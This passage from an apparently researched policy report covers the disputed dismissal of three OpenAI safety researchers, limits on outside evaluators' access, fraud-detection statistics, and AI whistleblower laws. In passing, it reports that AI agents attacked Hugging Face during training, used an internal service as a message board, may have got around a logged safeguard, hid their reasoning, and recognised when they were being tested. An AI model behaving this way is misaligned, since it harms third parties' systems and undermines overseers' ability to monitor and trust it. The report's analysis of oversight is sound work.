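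OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. The company said its investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Associated Press (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no more specific reason.

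OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, pointed out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it. OpenAI's actions on the rules for talking to outsiders are better evidence of whether it agrees.

### The missing evidence

OpenAI has not published the policies it says the three researchers broke, the findings of its investigation, or an example of information that reached the wrong person. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a legitimate reason, and a full explanation might reveal the secret it was trying to protect. But it could let an independent lawyer read the findings in confidence and say whether they support the dismissals.

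The researchers have published their letter and their own accounts, but not the authorisation Balesni describes, Wang's requests to the IT department or the Signal conversations. They may be unable to produce some of this because OpenAI kept their work messages and the disappearing messages may be gone. If those messages are gone, they cannot be used to establish whether anyone leaked a secret. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. He and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited disappearing messages as a reason for the dismissals, while the company says unapproved use of Signal was not the sole reason.

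The circumstantial evidence of retaliation is mixed. All three had spoken out publicly, which makes retaliation plausible. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. But after the dismissals, Joshua Achiam endorsed David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's safety culture while still working there, so the company evidently tolerates some public criticism.

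OpenAI may tolerate opinions but punish unapproved contact with outsiders about how its models work. That would be consistent with both what Korbak and Balesni say they heard and the company's statement. It would be the most worrying explanation for auditors, short of outright retaliation, because they need technical information far more than opinions.

### Earlier dismissals with contested reasons

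In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president responsible for product policy. She had opposed its plan for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, partly because she doubted OpenAI could keep it away from teenagers. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that OpenAI had dismissed her for alleged sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

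OpenAI gave a specific reason for dismissing her, which a court could test by hearing from the colleague and other witnesses. Without their testimony, outsiders again have only an allegation and a denial. The allegation could be true even if her opposition to adult mode also played a part in her dismissal.

The 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner is closer to the October case because it also involved an alleged leak. OpenAI dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at about the same time for the same alleged offence, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later publicly gave his account of what the company had held against him. Mowshowitz thinks this made OpenAI look worse and may explain why it said less in October.

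Several disputed dismissals at one company are grounds for suspicion. Confirming that suspicion would require knowing how often OpenAI dismisses staff who haven't criticised it, which an auditor could work out from personnel records.

### How an evaluator gets information

An outside evaluator who wants to find out whether a developer's agents attacked other companies' systems during training first has to agree on the scope with the developer. If they agree to examine only July, they will miss an attack in May, but an employee who remembers that attack can tell them about it. The scope of METR's work caused friction inside OpenAI, according to The Wall Street Journal's sources. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep third parties from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak says he worried that METR would get too little access.

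The evaluator then needs records, but can't ask for a log without knowing it exists. The records may also be incomplete, as METR's first set of transcripts was. A helpful employee will explain how the company selected the records and what it left out, but a cautious one can hand over what the evaluator asked for and say nothing more.

Records also need interpreting. Suppose a log shows that a safeguard blocked an agent at 14:05 and let the same action through at 14:20. The agent may have found a way around the safeguard, or an engineer may have switched it off to fix a fault. Someone on the team will probably know which. An evaluator who can't ask that person may report an attack that never happened or miss a real one.

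The last obstacle is publication. In June METR (2026) disclosed that its report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. A company can use such a review to protect a trade secret or to remove an embarrassing fact, and readers can't easily tell which it did.

An evaluator can often tell when a company restricts an audit. If the company refuses to provide a log, for example, the evaluator knows about the refusal and can report it if the contract allows. But if an employee is too cautious to mention the log, the evaluator won't know to ask for it. An audit could therefore become less thorough after a dismissal without the auditor noticing.

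It is unclear how much of METR's account of the Hugging Face attack depended on Korbak. METR could also question other researchers and read the agents' messages, so it might have established the scale of the attack without him.

Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but it's plausible even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had retaliated would have strong incentives not to admit it, so a denial can't do much to reassure the remaining staff.

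### OpenAI's reasons for controlling what staff share

A rival that learned how OpenAI's latest model works could save months of research, and a hostile government might want the same information. OpenAI can't protect such secrets if each employee decides alone what is safe to pass on. An employee may not realise that a detail that seems harmless can be revealing when combined with others.

Anthropic has a similar restriction. It announced in the autumn that METR's staff would have "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, but it told its employees not to share certain kinds of information with them, including model architectures. Excluding architectures is therefore not in itself evidence that OpenAI is hiding a safety problem.

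The architecture was also the safety problem. Wang, Korbak and Balesni worried about designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read, and an evaluator without access to the design will struggle to judge how serious that problem is. One compromise would be to let a few evaluators study the design on OpenAI's premises and publish only their conclusion about monitoring.

Agreed procedures for sharing documents can help employees too, because someone who uses an approved channel has a record of what they sent and who allowed it. But procedures protect employees only if they can find out what the rules are. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say that the rules for working with METR were still being worked out during the investigation. Publishing the rules that applied in August would do much to resolve this disagreement.

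OpenAI also deserves credit for letting METR in and inviting it back. METR (2026) wrote that OpenAI's willingness to share more data had greatly strengthened the report.

### The contracts with outside assessors

On 9 October, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. It named four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may see some of the same resources as OpenAI's own researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. The fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to abandon outside assessment has so far not come true.

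The terms are much narrower than Sam Altman had led people to expect. In September he called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a "great idea", as Koch and two other critics of the dismissals recall in their opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026).

| Assessor | Work agreed | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months examining whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to and can withhold information on security grounds |
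| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run; a broader test of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only in-house |
| Goodfire | Analyses the internals of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

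Apollo's terms show how a contract can restrict what employees tell an assessor. OpenAI approves a list of staff in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), published by Boise State Public Radio. An employee with a serious worry might therefore have to let the company know before explaining it to the assessors.

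Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule keeps gossip out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over undocumented facts that employees know. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes a further term that bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

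Sydney Von Arx, whose group found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She said interviews matter because "they tell you what you're missing," but she thought only two of the assessors could speak to employees at all. OpenAI's description mentions discussions with researchers more generally, so her count may be too low.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors may investigate and gives each one different terms. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but OpenAI itself concedes that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging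 that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". An assessor confined to a single training run could miss most of those incidents.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. All three dismissed researchers regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and that he asked colleagues why this was necessary after the pledge.

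On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might be unable to answer its main questions. These may be the same limits that Apollo described in November. Apollo's first report should show whether it got the evidence it needed.

### Counting what audits and employees reveal

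Some of what an audit reveals comes from employees who speak to the auditor with the company's permission. These conversations aren't insider disclosures, but they depend on the same willingness to speak. Employees also learn from audits. Jacob Coxon called METR's report on the Hugging Face attack "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment", and he resigned from Anthropic within days of reading it. Crediting METR's findings to audits and Coxon's warning to employees obscures how much each depended on the other channel.

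The invented example from the start shows how large the error could be. In it, other channels reveal 500 of 1,000 facts and employees reveal another 100. Suppose 100 of the 500 reach an auditor only because an employee mentions them. If fear silences those employees, other channels reveal only 400 facts. Employees still disclose 20% of the remaining 600, or 120, so the total falls from 600 to 520.

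If legal protection makes employees candid with auditors again and also raises the share they disclose from 20% to 35%, the total rises to 675 facts, a gain of 155. That is about twice the gain of 75 in the original calculation, which assumed that protection had no effect on audits. Nobody knows the real numbers for OpenAI, and a law against retaliation would not necessarily make employees candid again.

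Such a law would also need suitable audit contracts to have this effect, because an employee whom it fully protects may still be unable to speak to an Apollo assessor without OpenAI's involvement. Those contracts would not be enough without the law, since an employee who fears dismissal may keep quiet even if the auditor is free to talk to anyone.

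## Who uncovers wrongdoing in other industries

Nobody has counted how wrongdoing at AI companies comes to light, so advocates of whistleblower protection use figures on fraud in other industries. Ganz and Koch call whistleblower protections "extremely effective" because they uncover 40% of fraud in those industries, while internal audits uncover 16.5%. A legislator who believed this might well protect employees first and leave audits for later.

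### Where the 40% comes from

Nearly 40% of initial fraud detections came from employee tips, according to a 2018 law review article that Ganz and Koch cite. The article's source was a newspaper. The numbers match those in *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators. The survey covers 2,410 cases that the association's members investigated in 2014 and 2015. A tip led to the first detection in 39.1% of them, an internal audit in 16.5% and a management review in 13.4%.

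But the 39.1% covers tips from anyone, including customers, suppliers and competitors. Employees gave 51.5% of the tips, so they uncovered about 20% of the frauds (0.391 × 0.515), roughly half the figure in the law review article. Some anonymous tips presumably also came from employees, but counting all of them would raise the figure only to about 26%. External audits found another 3.8% of the frauds, so internal and external audits together found 20.3%, about as many as employees.

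The survey also can't measure what legal protection achieves, because it pools tips from 114 countries regardless of how well the law protected the people who came forward.

A more basic problem is that the employer is usually the victim in these cases. Occupational fraud means using one's job to get rich by misusing the employer's money or property, for example by submitting false invoices. The median loss was $150,000, and employers generally want to hear about such fraud. Most people who gave tips told someone inside the organisation, most often their direct supervisor. Fewer than one in ten went first to the police or a regulator, though about one in five did when the suspect was an executive. An engineer who tells a regulator that her company misreported a safety test is in a very different position from a clerk who tells his manager about a colleague's false invoices.

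The newest edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026), and the accounting firm Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* (2026) reports that 55% of the tips came from employees. Employees therefore uncovered about 24% of the frauds. The same calculation gives 22% for the previous edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024). Internal audits found 14% of the frauds in that edition, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are key to detecting potential fraud* (2024). So employees find more fraud than internal auditors, but their lead is much smaller than the gap between 40% and 16.5%.

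In the 2016 survey, external auditors examined the accounts of nearly 82% of the organisations but found only 3.8% of the frauds. ACFE points out that the typical external audit is not primarily designed to look for fraud. An auditor hired only to confirm that an AI company has published the right documents would be just as unlikely to find a concealed test result.

### Frauds by large American companies

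A better comparison for AI is fraud by a company's own management, which outsiders have to uncover. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started from 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed against companies between 1996 and 2004. They kept cases against American companies with assets of at least $750 million and removed weak ones, such as those that a court dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 frauds, including Enron and WorldCom, which the paper calls alleged because almost all the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

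For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed the fraud. At Enron they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower, because the scandal was already emerging when she spoke. They excluded frauds revealed by companies' own governance and calculated what share of the other 152 each type of source had exposed.

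Employees revealed 17% of these frauds, more than any other group. The 27 frauds they revealed were 12.5% of all 216. Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, revealed about 15% of these frauds, financial analysts about 14%, journalists 13%, industry-specific regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

Employees may play a larger role than the data show, because Dyck and colleagues could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off the person they credited. They also found that groups with inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to reveal a fraud. This advantage disappeared when they gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, while journalists' share rose to 24%. Outsiders apparently find large frauds worth the effort of investigating. Reporters also have plenty of reason to investigate frontier developers, which are famous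 and closely watched. But anyone investigating Enron could start from its published accounts, and nothing similar exists for a model used only in-house.

Dyck and colleagues also found no evidence that more employees spoke up because of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 reform of American corporate law that protected employees who reported fraud at listed companies. This is only weak evidence against the case for protection, since the data end soon after the act and contain only 27 employee cases in total. Auditors' share also jumped from 6% to 24% after a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud, so employees' share could have stayed flat or fallen even if more of them were speaking up.

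Financial rewards had a clearer effect. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can collect 15–30% of the money the government recovers. These rewards are available more often in healthcare, because the government pays for much of it. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in others. Successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. Healthcare also had a lower proportion of frivolous suits than other industries, which suggests that the rewards did not attract more baseless accusations.

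Employees and auditors who revealed wrongdoing often suffered for it. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Half of the auditors who revealed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors when someone else revealed the client's fraud. The auditors that AI developers hire under the Illinois law will have the same incentive to keep quiet.

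### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's random sample of thirty were insiders, far more than one might expect from the fraud counts. The difference is largely due to the two lists they drew on, one from Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. Such lists contain few auditors, inspectors or outside researchers. Only two of the thirty were definitely outsiders: Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and Erin Brockovich, who took on the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. The SEC, which accepts tips from anyone, found that 62% of its whistleblowers were insiders.

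Between 57% and 67% of the thirty suffered retaliation, which often went beyond harassment. Between 20% and 30% were unjustly dismissed, and at least four received death threats.

Beri and Baker warn that their sample includes only successful whistleblowers and is biased towards famous ones. They think this explains why just four of the thirty sought anonymity, since a named person makes a better news story. The retaliation rate could be too high if some cases became famous because the employer behaved so badly, or too low because the sample leaves out people whose employers silenced them before anyone listened.

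Successful cases also make whistleblowing look more productive than it is. Beri and Baker cite figures showing that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. A tip can be useful without earning an award, but someone has to read them all, and critics say the SEC has too few staff to do it. An agency receiving tips about AI would need people who can tell an alarming test result from an ordinary one.

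Half of the whistleblowers in the thirty cases first reported to someone inside their organisation. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside it. Many evidently tried reporting internally and found that it didn't work, which is the situation in which the Right to Warn signatories wanted protection.

### What a share of detections leaves out

Suppose the companies in an industry commit 100 frauds in a year. Employees reveal 20, auditors 10 and journalists 10, and nobody discovers the other 60. Employees revealed 50% of the detected frauds but only 20% of all frauds. If the companies had committed 1,000 frauds and the same 40 had come out, employees would still have revealed 50% of the detected frauds, but only 2% of the total. No survey of known cases can distinguish between these two scenarios. ACFE acknowledges that nobody can know exactly how much fraud goes undetected.

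A group's share of detected frauds also depends on how many the other groups find. Suppose auditors become more thorough and find 30 frauds instead of 10, and the additional 20 would otherwise have stayed hidden. Employees still reveal 20, but their share drops from 50% to 33% because the total rises from 40 to 60. If the companies had got rid of their auditors instead, employees' share would have risen to 67%, while the total would have fallen to 30.

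These surveys also attribute each fraud to whoever detected it first. If employees detected 20 frauds, but auditors would have found 15 of them a few months later, the employees exposed only five that would have been missed and 15 that would have been found later. Earlier detection can matter a great deal, but a share of detections doesn't measure it. The gain from protecting whistleblowers depends on the facts that other channels would miss, and these surveys don't count them.

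In ACFE's 2016 survey, tips uncovered 47.3% of the frauds at organisations with a reporting hotline and 28.2% at those without one. Hotlines probably encourage tips, but some of the difference may also come from organisation size. Larger organisations are more likely to have both a hotline and an internal audit department. Internal audit also uncovered a larger share of the frauds at organisations with hotlines, 18.4% against 13.4%, which the hotlines themselves can hardly explain.

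The percentages also depend on how detections are counted. In ACFE's 2006 survey, external audits found 12% of frauds, three times their share in 2016, but respondents could name more than one method of detection per case, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A 2007 draft by Dyck and colleagues put employees' share at 19% and auditors' at 14%, while the later version has 17% and 10%. National Whistleblower Center's *Whistleblowers Still the Best at Detecting Fraud* credits whistleblowers with 43% and professional auditors with 19%, using a survey by an audit firm. Across these counts, employees usually uncover more fraud than any one kind of auditor, and that ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages.

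### Theranos and Volkswagen

Theranos, a Californian start-up, claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Its own devices gave unreliable results, and it secretly ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. Tyler Shultz, a young employee, complained to the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, in 2014. He also wrote to New York's health regulator under a false name. He and a colleague, Erika Cheung, later became sources for The Wall Street Journal, which published its first exposé in October 2015.

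The month before, Cheung had written to the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories, and its inspectors arrived within days. They found problems that put patients in immediate danger. In 2016 Theranos voided two years of results from its devices.

The laboratory was due for regular inspections, so inspectors might have come without Cheung's letter, but she could tell the agency what to look for. An inspector who visited in 2013 had found only minor problems, and former employees later said the company had kept that inspector away from the room where it used its own devices. The agency, in turn, could demand records and issue official findings to support claims that had rested on the word of two junior employees against a company worth billions.

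Outsiders uncovered Volkswagen's emissions fraud by testing its cars on the road. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. The council hoped to show that diesel cars could meet strict American standards. The two Volkswagens had passed their laboratory tests, but on the road one emitted up to about 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other up to about 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

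Regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year, while the company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a supposed repair. In September 2015 it admitted that its software detected laboratory tests and fully turned on the emission controls only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Volkswagen's engineers began designing the software for American cars in 2006, so people inside the company knew about the cheating for about nine years without making it public. After road tests showed that something was wrong, an employee helped to explain it. According to the facts Volkswagen accepted in its 2017 guilty plea, the employee ignored managers' instructions in August 2015 and told California's regulator that the cars behaved differently in the laboratory.

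The main difference between the two cases is that outsiders could buy or rent a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, while Theranos kept its devices in its own laboratory. A released AI model is more like the car, and the researchers who found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki did something close to a road test. A model used only in-house is more like the Theranos devices. An inspector may be able to examine it, but needs to know that it exists and what to ask to see.

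### What carries over to AI

Some AI models recognise when someone is testing them, much as Volkswagen's cars did. As with the road tests, the obvious remedy is to observe a model in ordinary use. For an internal model, that requires access to the company's logs or an evaluator on the premises.

The Volkswagen case differs from AI in who knows about the cheating. Volkswagen's software recognised tests because engineers wrote it to, and any of them could have reported it. During training, a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and possibly without anyone noticing. Protecting employees can't reveal something that none of them knows, as the attack on Hugging Face also showed.

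Fraud is easier to prove than most of what employees have disclosed about AI companies. The law defines it, and it usually leaves invoices, bank transfers or false accounts that an investigator can trace. When someone revealed a fraud in Dyck and colleagues' sample, the company's shares fell by about 20% on average within two days, which helped the researchers confirm when the fraud had come to light. The road testers could also measure Volkswagen's emissions and compare them with a legal limit.

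Many AI risks have no such limit. OpenAI tested GPT-4o for a week, and its staff disagreed about whether that was long enough. No rule sets how often a model may hide its reasoning before a company has to stop using it. Beri and Baker expect would-be whistleblowers to struggle with this, for example when deciding whether an unreleased system is dangerous enough to report. They recommend an office to advise whistleblowers.

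Some disclosures about AI would resemble ordinary fraud. If a company claimed in a system card that a model had passed a test it had failed, an investigator could check the claim against the logs. California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a listed company that lied to investors about safety could also face a securities case. The fraud statistics are a reasonable guide to such cases, where employees and auditors would both be looking for a false statement in a record. They don't apply well to decisions like OpenAI's refusal to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account, where people largely agree on the facts but disagree about whether the company was wrong.

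The rewards that worked in healthcare would also be hard to reproduce for AI. Healthcare whistleblowers receive a share of the money the government recovers, but most unsafe decisions about AI don't involve taking the government's money. A share of the penalty would not be very tempting either. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so even a 30% share would be at most $300,000 per violation, a little over half of a typical Anthropic engineer's annual pay.

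Fraud investigators can also work more slowly. The typical fraud in ACFE's 2026 survey had lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, according to Folsom Local News. A company that discovers a theft after a year can still dismiss the thief and sue for the money. A developer that releases a dangerous model, or starts using one to train its successor, may have replaced that model 12 months later, and by then the people who objected can no longer affect the decision.

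## Which of these disclosures the law protects

Whistleblower laws protect only certain people who give certain facts to certain recipients. Most sources in the cases above went to reporters or the public, and neither California's laws nor the federal bill introduced in 2025 would protect them for that. Supporters of AI whistleblower laws tend to cite the information gap as a reason for the laws without addressing these limits. After senators introduced the federal bill, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that employees had "firsthand knowledge" of dangerous practices and that the bill would stop fear of retaliation from silencing them, according to Senator Coons's office (2025).

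### Who may tell what to whom

California's SB 53 and Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code are in force, as is the EU's Whistleblower Directive. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is still a bill.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may disclose | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | Employees in California, in any industry | A suspected violation of state or federal law, or of a local, state or federal regulation | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Damages, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 |
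| SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's safety rules | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | A lawsuit, court orders against retaliation, and legal fees |
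| EU directive, applied to the AI Act | Current, former and prospective workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | A suspected breach of the AI Act | The employer, a national authority or the AI Office; the public, under conditions | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A security lapse, a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond to a serious danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague with power to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

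### California

The Institute for Law & AI's guide *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 the most important existing protection for staff at frontier developers, most of which have their headquarters in California. The section's main gap is that it covers only violations of law, a limit the Right to Warn signatories complained of.

LawAI wrote this before SB 53 passed. SB 53 made section 1102.5 more useful, because any employee in California who reports that a large developer has broken its own safety framework or made false statements about catastrophic risk is now reporting a violation of law. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, a company misrepresented a dangerous test result. An employee who reported that to a state agency today would have a good claim to protection, even if she worked in recruiting and had only heard about the result from a colleague.

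SB 53's whistleblower clause therefore matters most for dangers that break no law, but it covers far fewer people. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, would probably have qualified, while Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, probably would not. Contractors don't qualify, though the version LawAI examined included them. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

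The danger must also meet SB 53's catastrophic-risk threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that the federal bill's standard suits uncertain AI risks better. The legislature lowered California's threshold from 100 people in the version LawAI analysed, but the law still counts only certain kinds of harm. It would probably not cover a model that gave terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives, one of LawAI's examples.

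Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on what the company is doing about their report, and share reports with directors at least quarterly. Neither this channel nor OpenAI's hotline provides the anonymous route to outsiders that the Right to Warn letter requested.

Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of a trade secret, and a test result from an unreleased model may well be a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, as LawAI explains, shields people from lawsuits and prosecution if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law could therefore face a lawsuit over the secret even if SB 53 protected her job.

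A few states go further than section 1102.5, though their laws don't help an engineer in San Francisco. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception to the rule that states protect only reports of illegality, but LawAI points out that Illinois also protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger".

### Europe

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. To be protected, a worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach that has happened or very likely will. She can go to an authority without telling her employer. If the employer then dismisses her, it has to prove that it did so for other reasons. It can't enforce a confidentiality agreement against her if she reasonably thought the disclosure was necessary to reveal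 the breach, and similar rules apply to trade secrets.

Unlike California's laws and the federal bill, the directive also protects some disclosures to the public. A worker may go public if she has reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She may do so immediately if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, or that reporting to it would expose her to retaliation.

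The directive would give staff at frontier developers generous protection, but most of them work outside the EU. It operates through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer whom OpenAI fires in San Francisco can hardly rely on it. Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, also outside the EU. An employee in California could report a breach of the AI Act to the AI Office, but section 1102.5 would protect her only if she also had reason to think the company had broken an American law. Like section 1102.5, the directive protects workers only if they suspect a breach of the law, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models that a company uses only in-house.

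### The federal bill

The federal bill would fill that gap. It defines an "AI violation" to include any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The employee need only reasonably believe that such a failure has occurred. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal whistleblower law has used this standard for decades, and that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up.

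The bill also covers any security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system, even if the lapse breaks no law.

The bill's wording is open to some dispute. It protects reports of a *failure to respond* to a danger, so a company could argue that an employee who spoke on the day of an alarming test, before managers had decided anything, had no failure to report. It also protects only "lawful" acts. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act applies only to suspected violations of law, so a company might claim that an employee who told a regulator about a legal but dangerous model had unlawfully revealed a trade secret and lost the bill's protection. A court might well reject that argument, but an employee would still have to consider it before speaking. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to every disclosure the bill protects.

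Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill borrows its procedure from the law that protects airline whistleblowers, one of several industry-specific laws that Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* cites as precedents. Under that procedure, an employee who was dismissed would have to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. The employer would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

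This burden of proof may matter more than the money. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove that OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister was retaliation. OpenAI has never published the findings on which it says it dismissed three safety researchers in October. If a court found that a protected report had contributed to any of these dismissals, the company would have to produce its evidence or lose the case.

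Whistleblowers could miss the bill's deadlines without realizing it. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill gives them six years to file a claim, but that limit applies to lawsuits. The airline procedure allows only 90 days for the initial complaint to the Department of Labor, and the bill appears to adopt that deadline too. Someone who spent a year deciding whether to fight might miss it.

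Under the bill, no contract could waive the employee's rights, and a company could not force her into arbitration first. If the bill had been law in 2024, OpenAI's exit agreement could not have stopped a former employee from going to Congress, and cancelling her equity for doing so would have been illegal retaliation. The bill would not have protected her if she had criticised OpenAI in a newspaper.

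### Where the bills stand

As of early December 2026, none of this is federal law. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the Senate referred it to its labour committee. Representative Jay Obernolte led the House version, H.R. 3460, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025).

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say this version strengthens the proposal by adding contractors, but the 2025 bill already covers them. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning the senators had filed it but the Senate had not voted on it.

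The defence bill then stalled. The House passed its own version, but on 14 July the Senate voted 50–46 on opening debate, short of the 60 votes needed, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports. In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill on its own by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. On 5 November, Legal 500 still described the bill as pending.

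The protections could still make it into the final defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still circulating proposals for the bill, chiefly on chip exports. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the bill at the same time as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If the protections are left out, the whistleblower bill will expire with this Congress on 3 January 2027, and its supporters will have to start again.

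Democrats will then control both chambers, which won't necessarily hurt a bill with sponsors from both parties. Whistleblower protections could also pass as part of other bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes them alongside transparency rules and independent verification.

### A warning on 28 June

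The attack on Hugging Face shows how the laws differ in practice. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI responders found agents using an internal service as a message board. Suppose one of the responders had told California's attorney general the next day that the hacking tests had to stop.

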